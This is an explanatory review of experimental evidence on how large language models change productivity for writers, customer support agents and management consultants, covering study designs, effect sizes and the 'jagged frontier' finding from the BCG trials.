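# How much large language models raise productivity in different professions: the evidence from field experiments

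## What a productivity experiment measures

Large language models are programs that write text, including computer code, in reply to written instructions. Many office workers first encountered them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months economists had begun testing how it affected people's work. Most of these tests concern productivity, meaning how much work a person gets done in a given time and how good that work is.

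The productivity effects listed in Alex Imas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), range from large gains to losses. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers finished a set exercise 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as the developer types. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in projects they knew well when they could use the AI tools of that year. Both studies tested programmers, so profession alone cannot explain the gap. Some of it comes from differences in the people and the tools, but much of it probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers measured.

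### An early trial with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers online. They had worked in their occupations for about ten years on average. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled work in their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task under the same conditions. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, got a short introduction to it and could use it on the second task if they liked. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that both groups had to open an account.

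This is a randomized controlled trial, meaning that chance decides who may use the tool, so the two halves differ on average only in access. Without random assignment, comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't would also pick up the effects of whatever led the users to try it.

To measure time, Noy and Zhang asked participants how long they had taken and checked the answers against snapshots of each text saved every minute. To measure quality, they paid experienced people from the same occupations to grade the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them. Three graders read each text, and they agreed only moderately (the correlation between two graders' marks was 0.44). Most participants earned a dollar for every grade point, and some earned a further $3 for a 6 or a 7, so they had a reason to write well.

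With ChatGPT, time fell by 0.8 standard deviations and quality rose by 0.4. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around the mean, and researchers use it to compare effects measured in different units, such as minutes and grades. First-task times had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 minutes, so 0.8 standard deviations is about 11 minutes. On the second task, people averaged 27 minutes without ChatGPT and 17 with it, or 37% less. Someone who needs 37% less time can do about 59% more tasks in an hour, and studies report the result either way. The average grade was 3.79 without ChatGPT and 4.54 with it. This difference of 0.75 points slightly overstates the effect, because the ChatGPT group had already scored 0.17 points higher on the first task, before the lottery could have affected grades. Subtracting that leaves a gain of just under 0.6 points.

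These figures are average effects, meaning the mean difference in outcome between people with the tool and people without it. A different sample of 444 people would have given somewhat different figures. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as the range of effects compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For the grades, it ran from 0.27 to 0.63 standard deviations, or roughly a third to four fifths of a point. The trial therefore gives good evidence that quality rose but only a rough estimate of how much.

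Noy and Zhang published the final version, with 453 participants, in *Science* in July 2023. They reported that time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%, the figures that later writers mostly quote. The quality figure measures a rise in grades, and nobody knows whether a press release graded 4.5 is worth 18% more to a company than one graded 3.8.

The averages also combine quite different effects on different people. People who had done badly on the first task gained one to two grade points and saved about ten minutes, while people who had done well kept their grade and saved about as much time. Some of the weaker writers' improvement would have happened anyway, since a bad first grade is partly bad luck, but the control group shows how much change to expect without ChatGPT. In that group, the correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41, compared with only 0.14 in the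 group with ChatGPT, as Noy and Zhang report in the final text. This is an example of heterogeneity, meaning differences in the effect between people, tasks, firms or studies beyond chance variation. Neither group did worse here, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for researchers who run such trials, includes the warning that a good average can hide harm to some of the people in it.

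### What a set exercise leaves out

Most participants with ChatGPT edited its text very little or not at all. A third told Noy and Zhang that they had submitted its first answer unedited. About half had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and the finished texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. To a large extent, the trial measured how long people take to hand over a task that a chatbot can do by itself.

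Noy and Zhang acknowledge that they chose tasks for which this works. The exercises called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, fitted into a short prompt, and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular firm. The participants also worked alone, with no colleague to approve the email and no customer to report a mistake in it later. In an office, some of the ten minutes would go into checking. Noy and Zhang expected direct effects in the real economy to be somewhat lower than in their experiment, and their follow-up survey two weeks later is consistent with that. Although 34% of the ChatGPT group had used the tool in their own jobs in the past week, against 18% of the control group, users now rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information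 about their company or customers.

It is also unclear what the graders were rewarding. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalyzes the emails that managers and human resources staff wrote in the trial and shows that ChatGPT strongly changed which words and phrases appeared in them. Better phrasing may well be better work, but it may also impress a grader more than it helps the employees who receive the email.

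GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the gains from newer models have been uneven. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did set tasks of about 26 minutes with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, about the same gain as Noy and Zhang had found with GPT-3.5. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 when working alone, but people who used them scored only about 4.35, no higher than people with weak models. Participants had only a chat window, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models add when they have tools to carry out work in other programs.

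### Field experiments and staggered rollouts

A field experiment is a randomized trial run on people doing their real work rather than set exercises, but the boundary is not sharp. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, name six factors that give an experiment its field context: who the subjects are, what information they bring, the commodity, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the environment. The ChatGPT trial had real professionals and fairly realistic tasks, but the stakes were a few dollars and the environment was a website.

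Effects tend to be smaller in settings closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, and notes that over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) statistically pools the results of programming studies from laboratories, companies and open-source projects, and finds that the setting accounts for about 36% of the heterogeneity between studies. Some of that share may have other causes, since company studies can also differ from laboratory studies in their tools and participants.

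Experiments in real workplaces are harder to control than those in a laboratory. People in the control group can open a free chatbot on their own account or copy a template from a colleague in the same office who has the tool. Either makes the measured difference between the groups too small. The supplier may also update the model halfway through, so the trial ends with a different tool from the one it started with.

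Many employers will not assign a new tool by lottery, but they do introduce it in stages. A staggered rollout study uses the delay to compare workers or firms that receive the tool earlier with those that receive it later or never. Suppose one support team gets the tool in March and a second in September. Between February and April, the first team goes from 50 solved cases a day to 60, and the second from 50 to 54. The second team had no tool yet, so its 4 extra cases must come from something else, perhaps a quiet season or a better product. Subtracting those 4 from the first team's gain of 10 leaves an estimated effect of 6 cases a day.

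If the adoption dates are random, this method is nearly as good as a trial. Athey and Imbens (2018) prove in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that the standard calculation then gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects. When managers or workers choose the dates, the estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers usually check whether the teams followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a software company with a public target for raising output, developers who adopted AI tools and those who did not had followed similar trends before adoption, but the adopters might have started responding to the target in the same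 month they adopted the tools. The researchers could make that explanation less likely, partly because the non-adopters faced the same target, but they could not rule it out.

### Speed, quantity, quality and revenue

What a study measures matters as much as how it compares people. Speed is the time taken to finish one piece of work, quantity is the number of pieces finished in a week or a month, quality is how good the work is according to a competent judge or a later test, and revenue is what customers pay. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a gain in one does not imply a gain in the others.

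Quantity and quality are the measures that diverge most often. Imas reports a study of the book trade by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2026), which found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025, as language models spread, while their average quality fell. However, the thousand leading new titles each month in each category were better than before. At three companies that randomly chose which developers got a coding assistant, those with the tool started 38% more builds (attempts to turn code into a running program), but the share that succeeded fell by more than five percentage points.

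Working faster does not necessarily mean producing more either. A marketer who finishes a press release ten minutes early may write another, improve the first or stop work early. Revenue is tied even less directly to speed, because it also depends on whether customers want more of the product and on what competitors do with the same tool. A firm could cut its writing time by a third and see no change in sales. Two studies of the same profession may therefore disagree because they measured different outcomes, which is worth checking before looking for other explanations.

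### Access, use and the job as a whole

Take-up is the share of people offered a tool who use it, and in most workplaces some people never do. The effect of access is the effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they use it, and it is usually smaller than the effect on users.

Suppose a firm employs 200 analysts who each finish 10 reports a week, and gives 100 of them, chosen by lottery, a licence for a chatbot. Forty use it and finish 12 reports, while the other sixty ignore it and still finish 10. Licence holders now average 10.8 reports, so the effect of access is 0.8 of a report, or 8%. The effect on users is 2 reports, or 20%. In a real trial, researchers can't observe what users would have done without the tool, and comparing them with non-users would be unfair because the users may already have been faster. Researchers therefore divide the effect of access by take-up, the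 share of licence holders who used the tool, which here gives 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 reports. Jakiela, in *Treatment-on-the-Treated*, states that this step requires the offer to work only through use. That condition fails if the sixty learn tricks from the forty, or if the manager raises everybody's quota once the licences arrive.

If some of the control group also uses the tool, the effect on users is the effect of access divided by the difference in usage rates between the groups. In the ChatGPT trial, about 80% of those offered the tool used it, as did 10–20% of the control group. Dividing the saving of about 10 minutes by this gap of 60 to 70 points gives roughly 15 minutes for people who used the tool only because they were offered it. An employer considering licences for a whole department needs the effect of access, while a worker who has already decided to use the tool will care more about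 the effect on users. Newspapers seldom make clear which effect they are reporting.

The numbers so far are for tasks, meaning single pieces of work with their own result, such as a press release. A job is made up of many tasks, and a marketer also spends time on meetings, budgets, calls to printers and waiting for somebody to approve the text. If writing fills a tenth of the week, a 37% saving on it frees less than 4% of the week. Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it, and that tasks done without AI may even take longer when nobody has reorganised them around the new output.

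## Customer support agents

Support agents spend most of their day answering customers, so a tool that speeds up this one task can change their total output. Employers also record the messages, the times and often whether the agent solved the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used such records to follow 5,172 agents through about 3 million chats at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered questions about topics such as payroll, taxes and account access. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

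The final version of the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but most of the agents given the tool got it in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT came out. The results are therefore for a very early language model.

### How the assistant worked

An outside AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. It trained the model further on the software company's past support conversations, labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. Conversations by top performers counted for more. In another round, the AI company trained the model to favor replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document, and to avoid unprofessional language. The model learned from the examples what good agents do, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution, so nobody had to write these practices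 down.

During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. Only the agent saw these, and the agent could send a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it. If the model had too few past cases on a topic, it made no suggestions. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received.

### Comparing agents who started at different times

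The company staggered the rollout of the assistant because each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people taught these sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of agents. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait, which meant that close colleagues started at different times. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare changes in output over the same months between agents with and without the assistant.

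The assistant raised the number of customer issues agents resolved per hour by an estimated 0.30, or 15% of the 2.0 they resolved before receiving it. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 19%. This estimate compares each agent with their own earlier record and adjusts for the normal improvement that comes with time in the job. Without the adjustment for time in the job, the estimated gain is 0.37 issues per hour. With adjustments only for month and location, it is 0.47. The unadjusted difference is much larger, since agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues per hour and agents who never received it resolved 1.7, but the agents who later received it were already resolving more issues than the others.

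Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's starting date with one predicted from when the first person on the team started, which depends less on a manager's opinion of the individual agent. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues per hour, so favouritism towards promising agents probably doesn't explain the result. The company also ran a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, with similar effects. However, the researchers had no record of who was in the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the treated agents with everyone else, which loses most of the benefit of randomizing.

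Most of the 15% productivity gain came from agents handling more chats. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly because they could run more at once. The share of issues resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

### New agents and experienced agents

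Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. With it, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Less experienced agents also gained more, even when compared with agents of equal skill. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job had no measurable gain. Their 2023 working paper reported slightly different gains, 14% on average and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers, and these figures are still cited.

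New agents also learned the job faster with the assistant. Those who had it from their first day went from resolving 1.8 issues per hour to about 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

The most skilled fifth of agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of issues and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The most experienced agents finished each chat a little faster, also with a small loss of quality. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the AI's suggestions may distract good agents or tempt them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Skilled agents still followed more of the suggestions over time, although they had little to gain from them.

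The company may also have benefited in ways that issues per hour doesn't measure. Customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. Agents with less than six months in the job left at a rate about 10 percentage points below the usual 25%. The second result is less certain because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

### Does the assistant pass on what the best agents do?

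Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant spreads the best agents' habits to everyone else. Weak agents get new solutions and better phrasing, while top agents mostly get suggestions that match what they already do. This explanation fits how the AI company trained the model and which agents gained most. It also fits the finding that agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed more may have differed in other ways.

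The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, once because an engineer crashed it during a load test. During these breakdowns, agents' chats were still shorter than before they had the assistant, which suggests that they had learned from it and weren't only copying its suggestions. The difference grew with the months they had spent using it, and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. The size of the effect is hard to believe, though, because chats were 15–25% shorter during breakdowns and only 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working, which would mean that agents worked faster without it. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats that came in during them may have been easier.

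Agents' English also became clearer and more like that of a native speaker, especially in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the similarity between strong and weak agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Weak agents changed their writing more than strong ones did. They may have been picking up the strong agents' style, but both groups were sending text from the same program, which would have made their chats more alike even if nobody had learned anything.

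The time the assistant saved depended on how common the customer's problem was. Half of all chats were about payroll, taxes or accounts, and these became about 10% shorter. Chats about moderately rare topics became 14% shorter, and those about the rarest topics 11%. Agents already know how to deal with common problems, and the model's training data contains too few examples of very rare ones. It contains enough examples of moderately rare problems for the model to help, but an individual agent usually hasn't handled enough of them to learn what to do. Among topics that were equally common across the company, the assistant saved more time on those the agent had seldom handled.

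This makes it fairly likely that the assistant supplies experience that an agent lacks. It is less clear that the experience has to come from the best agents, because links to the right document would also help most with unfamiliar problems, and suggestions learned from average agents might too. A trial comparing an assistant trained mainly on top performers with one trained on ordinary agents could separate these explanations, but the study covered only one product.

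### Conditions that favoured the assistant

Some features of this workplace suited the tool unusually well. As Imas notes, the work consists mostly of text, its results are easy to measure, and a language model is good at finding patterns in old conversations. The company also had a large archive of solved cases and a fairly stable product. A company that has just launched a product has no such archive, and if the product changes quickly, a model trained on old chats may recommend outdated solutions.

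Pay may also have encouraged agents to use the time they saved to take more chats. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's income, and the bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of issues resolved.

Results from a 2020 model are also a poor guide to the effects of current ones. A newer model might be useful with a much smaller archive, or help experienced agents more. It could also answer customers by itself, which would make the gain per agent less relevant.

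### A trial at a meal delivery company

In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a similar assistant at an American meal delivery company in 2021. The assistant's developer had trained it on more than 3 million customer service conversations. The company chose at random when each chat agent would get it, which is a stronger design than the rollout at the software company, although the trial was much smaller.

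*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the results, reports that the 138 agents replied 22% faster with the assistant, and that their messages showed more empathy and contained more information. The estimated gain in reply speed for a hypothetical agent on their first day was 70%, but that figure is probably an extrapolation. Zhang and Narayandas split the agents at 190 days of experience in the appendix to the full study, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, and the effect on reply time was only about a third larger for the newer half.

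The result agrees in direction with the software company's, but faster replies did not always resolve the customer's issue. When customers complained again about a recurring problem such as late deliveries, agents answered faster but the customers were hardly any happier, because a better message does not fix a late delivery. Speed sometimes did harm, because customers who had just come from a failed chatbot suspected that a very fast agent was another bot.

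Agents who handled only chats were happier once they had the assistant, but those who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no such help, felt worse on the days they did that work.

### A smaller effect at Alibaba

In early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba ran a much larger trial on its shopping site Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, about half of them, chosen by lottery, had an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen language models to suggest what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

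Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. The effect was small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. But low use explains only part of the gap with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, in which access alone shortened chats by 8.5%. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%.

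Differences in the work probably explain much of the rest of the difference. At the software company, agents' work was mostly diagnosing problems, whereas Taobao agents need only about 36 seconds of a chat lasting less than eight minutes to identify the problem. The assistant made this step 7.9% faster, which saves about three seconds. Agents can spend much of the remaining time waiting for a seller or for approval of a refund. Alibaba's rules also fix what an agent may offer, so a better diagnosis often leads to the same solution.

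The two studies agree more closely on who benefits. On Taobao, chats became 5.7% shorter for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, and these agents' ratings rose by 0.81 points. The top fifth's ratings fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. These top agents were also newcomers, so losses are not limited to people with long experience.

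The ratings figures may be too large, however, because some of the lowest-rated agents would have improved anyway, as with the weaker writers in the ChatGPT trial. The average rating in this group rose from 2.18 to 2.98 with the assistant. Ni and colleagues attribute 0.81 points to the tool, which would mean that none of the rise was ordinary recovery. Some of the decline among the highest-rated agents could likewise have happened without the tool.

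Ni and colleagues have some separate evidence that the best agents really got worse. When these agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a conversation. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. Another explanation is that good agents have nothing to learn from the assistant, and both could be true.

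### When the AI answers the customer

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested a system that talks to customers itself while a worker supervises and takes over if necessary. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, covers 647 workers, 302 of whom supervised the system for 17 days while also handling their other chats. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

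Only about 6% of chats were standardized enough for the AI to attempt. These became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. The AI finished about a third of its chats without help. These took 65% less time than similar chats handled by people, and customers were no more likely to come back, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated, since it resolved their problems about as often as people did.

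Chats often took longer when the AI handed them over to a person. When the AI couldn't solve a technical problem and a worker took over, ratings stayed at the usual level, but the chat took 19% longer than one that a person had handled from the start. When the AI called in a worker because the customer was already annoyed, the chat took 41% longer and the rating was 0.93 points lower. Workers also put less effort into these chats and sent fewer messages. They did better when they stepped in early on their own initiative. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result because the researchers could not assign the type of handover at random and had to match similar chats instead.

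Workers who supervised the AI also did slightly better in the chats they still handled themselves. These chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched between customers less often. Chat duration probably understates the labour saved, since a worker may spend almost no time on a chat that the AI finishes alone. But so few chats went to the AI that even a large saving on each could add only a little to what a worker got done in a day.

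## Management consultants

A consultant's output is harder to measure than a support agent's. Consultants read a client's figures, interview its staff and write recommendations, and it may take years to find out whether the advice was good. The main trials have therefore used set exercises that take an hour or two and other people can grade.

The best-known experiment with consultants took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 758 of its consultants, most of them early in their careers. The experiment ran in May and June 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The researchers circulated a working paper that September, but the final version came out in *Organization Science* only in March 2026, almost three years after the experiment.

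Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4 in a chat window, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good instructions for it. The consultants worked on set exercises, so the study is closer to Noy and Zhang's trial than to a field experiment, despite the words "field experimental evidence" in the paper's subtitle. The stakes were higher than in that trial, though, because taking part counted towards the annual bonus, the weakest 5% lost this credit, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%. Of the consultants who had GPT-4, 97.6% used it, so the effect of having access is practically the same as the effect of using it.

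### A new shoe and a choice of brand

About half of the consultants (385) had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe for a fictional footwear company. They worked through 18 tasks, including listing at least ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, describing a prototype, dividing the market into customer groups, and writing a 500-word memo to the boss and a press release. The last task, outlining a long magazine article, was meant to fill any remaining time. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10, with three graders per answer.

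The other 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise the head of Kleding, a fictional company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to write a note of 500 to 750 words recommending one brand to invest in for revenue growth and suggesting ways to improve it. They received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the correct interpretation of the figures, although the spreadsheet looked sufficient by itself. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions and all the material, it did not account for this and gave the wrong answer.

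Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. The averages for the main exercises were as follows:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average grade (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: share with the correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
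| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: grade for the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### Gains on the shoe exercise

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that consultants with GPT-4 finished more tasks in the first exercise and worked faster, averaged across the two groups that had the model. The control group completed 82% of the questions, and the consultants with GPT-4 completed 10 percentage points more, a 12.2% increase. They also took 25.1% less time to reach the last question. The consultants had little reason to hurry, however, because they had to stay for the full 90 minutes and BCG does not judge them by how early they finish work, as long as it is on time.

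Grades rose by about 1.4 points, or 32%. Mollick (2023), one of the researchers, gave a figure of 40% in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* when the working paper came out. The percentage depends heavily on how strict the grader is. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the control group averaged 7.1 instead of 4.4, so almost the same gain in points came to only 17–19%.

Business students might reward fluent text, so the researchers also hired design students with experience in footwear. Their grades for the full set of answers showed an even larger gain, of 1.6 to 1.7 points. But when design students rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately, the ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored only 12–14% higher. GPT-4 may have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them. Mollick adds that the results produced with AI were somewhat alike, which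 matters to a firm that wants many different ideas.

Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first exercise and those who scored in the top half both improved with GPT-4, but the bottom half improved more. Mollick puts the bottom half's gain at 43%, though part of that is probably because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. That tendency cannot explain the top half's improvement. By contrast, the best support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gained almost nothing.

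### Losses on the brand exercise

On the Kleding case, consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but a drop of that size from the control group's 84.5% is about 23%. Wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%. The 95% confidence intervals for the drop are wide, at roughly 4 to 24 points for GPT-4 alone and 14 to 35 points for GPT-4 with training.

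The consultants who had received training did worst. They also finished fastest, so the training may have led them to trust the model more and check it less. But the difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without training could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Other graders, who did not know the right answer, judged how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was. Notes written with GPT-4 scored higher, including those that recommended the wrong brand. This could make mistakes harder to catch in a consulting firm, because a manager who reads a well-argued note has less reason to check the spreadsheet.

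### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the opposite results with the idea of a "jagged technological frontier", the boundary between tasks on which AI improves people's work and tasks on which it makes their work worse. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on different sides of it. The two exercises did, even though the researchers designed them to be about equally complex for a consultant.

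Mollick compares the frontier to an invisible castle wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. In 2023, GPT-4 could write a sonnet but could not reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words, because language models process text in pieces that do not match whole words. A person would expect the second task to be no harder than the first. A single consulting project can contain tasks on both sides of the frontier, and good results on one task may encourage the consultant to trust the model on the next.

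Mollick thinks the consultants did worse with the model because they had stopped paying attention. Its wrong answer alone does not explain the loss, since they were free to ignore it and most would have found the right brand without help. People who seldom see a tool fail may not bother to check it. Mollick cites an earlier experiment in which Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a very good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with a weaker one or none.

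The researchers chose both exercises based on how GPT-4 performed on them, so neither the 32% gain nor the 19-point loss estimates the average effect on a consultant's work. They built the Kleding case to make GPT-4 fail, testing and revising it until it did. Mollick writes that it was hard to find a task that consultants could solve and GPT-4 could not. The researchers also tested the shoe questions in advance to make sure that the model did well on them. Averaging the two results would not give the average effect either, because nobody knows how much of a consultant's work resembles either exercise.

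Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task outside the frontier and that their preregistered plan did not mention a jagged frontier. The idea is therefore an interpretation of the results, not a prediction the experiment confirmed. The result still shows that skilled people can do worse with a tool on work they know. The exercise was the kind of case BCG uses in its job interviews, although the researchers had adapted it.

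The other objection is that GPT-4 is old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and all their results come from the April 2023 version. In a talk published by Sana Labs, Mollick said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, suddenly became good at tasks that earlier models had done badly. A current model would probably solve the Kleding case, and consultants who followed its advice would be right more often.

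However, the frontier can stay jagged even as it moves. Mollick (2025) notes in *The Shape of AI* that models had become very good at hard mathematics, which was outside the frontier until recently, but were still bad at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. The particular case is therefore out of date as a test of models, but the finding about people who follow a confident wrong answer may still hold.

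### Data science without the training

BCG ran another trial in March and April 2024, which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Consultants attempted data science tasks that were outside their skills and that BCG would normally give to specialists. Of the 986 consultants randomly assigned to a group, 573 began the experiment and 487 finished it. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and about 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group had similar training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

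Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks:

- The coding task was to write a program in Python that cleaned and combined two sets of customer data and found the five customers with the highest average costs. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.
- The statistics task was to find mistakes in a plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpret graphs and calculate probabilities.
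- The prediction task was to use past international football results to estimate how predictable each match was.

BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with researchers at OpenAI. They made sure that ChatGPT could explain the methods but would get the answers wrong if a consultant left everything to it.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the study by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, also compared the consultants with 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI. On coding, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below. ChatGPT also narrowed the gap from 32 points to 12 on statistics and from 43 to 26 on prediction.

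The coding score is the share of ten steps that a consultant got right, so a program with eight correct steps can still give the wrong list of customers. Only five consultants with ChatGPT got the whole task right, and nobody did without it. For a manager who needs a finished analysis, the benefit was much smaller than the 49-point gain in the coding score.

In the earlier version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with ChatGPT did about as well as data scientists on coding, because the difference was within the margin of error. In the current version, they reject the hypothesis that the consultants matched the data scientists. Consultants who could already code scored only about 5 points below the data scientists on coding and statistics. But the data scientists had to work without AI, which they would not normally do today, and they would probably have scored higher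 with it.

More consultants handed in work in the group with ChatGPT than in the group without it (167 against 133 on the coding task), so the researchers were comparing scores from groups that were no longer quite randomly split. Wiles and colleagues tested the results by assuming unfavourable patterns of dropout, and the main gains remained statistically significant.

### Better scores, but no more knowledge

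After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on subjects such as missing data and the probability of getting three heads in a row. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group, even on questions related to the tasks they had done. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

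The test was short and followed at most three hours of work under time pressure, so it can't show what people would learn from months of use. The support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seemed to keep some of their improvement when their assistant broke down, but they had used it for much longer and on work they did every day.

Using ChatGPT did not teach the consultants where it fails. Wiles and colleagues asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of a set of problems. On four problems that it could not solve, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, the consultants who had just practised with it for three hours rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. This supports the claim that it is hard to tell which tasks the model can do.

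Whether a task lies inside the frontier also seems to depend on the person as well as the model. GPT-4 alone gave wrong answers to both the Kleding case and the data science tasks, yet it made consultants worse at the Kleding case and better at the data science tasks. The most likely reason is that most consultants could solve the Kleding case themselves, so following the model led them away from a correct answer. Few could write a working Python program, so even flawed help was useful. Mistakes may also be easier to notice in a program than in a business recommendation, because a faulty program often fails to run.

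### Pay per minute with 13 models

Both trials at BCG tested only GPT-4. Merali's 2025 trial tested 13 models, included data analysts and managers as well as consultants, and compared two types of task. The analytical tasks included interpreting a test of four designs for an online checkout page, choosing a steel supplier and planning a skincare company's response to a viral complaint. The multi-step tasks also required other tools or long documents. In one, managers had to draw up a project schedule in a spreadsheet, and in another, consultants had to find exact figures in two long International Monetary Fund reports.

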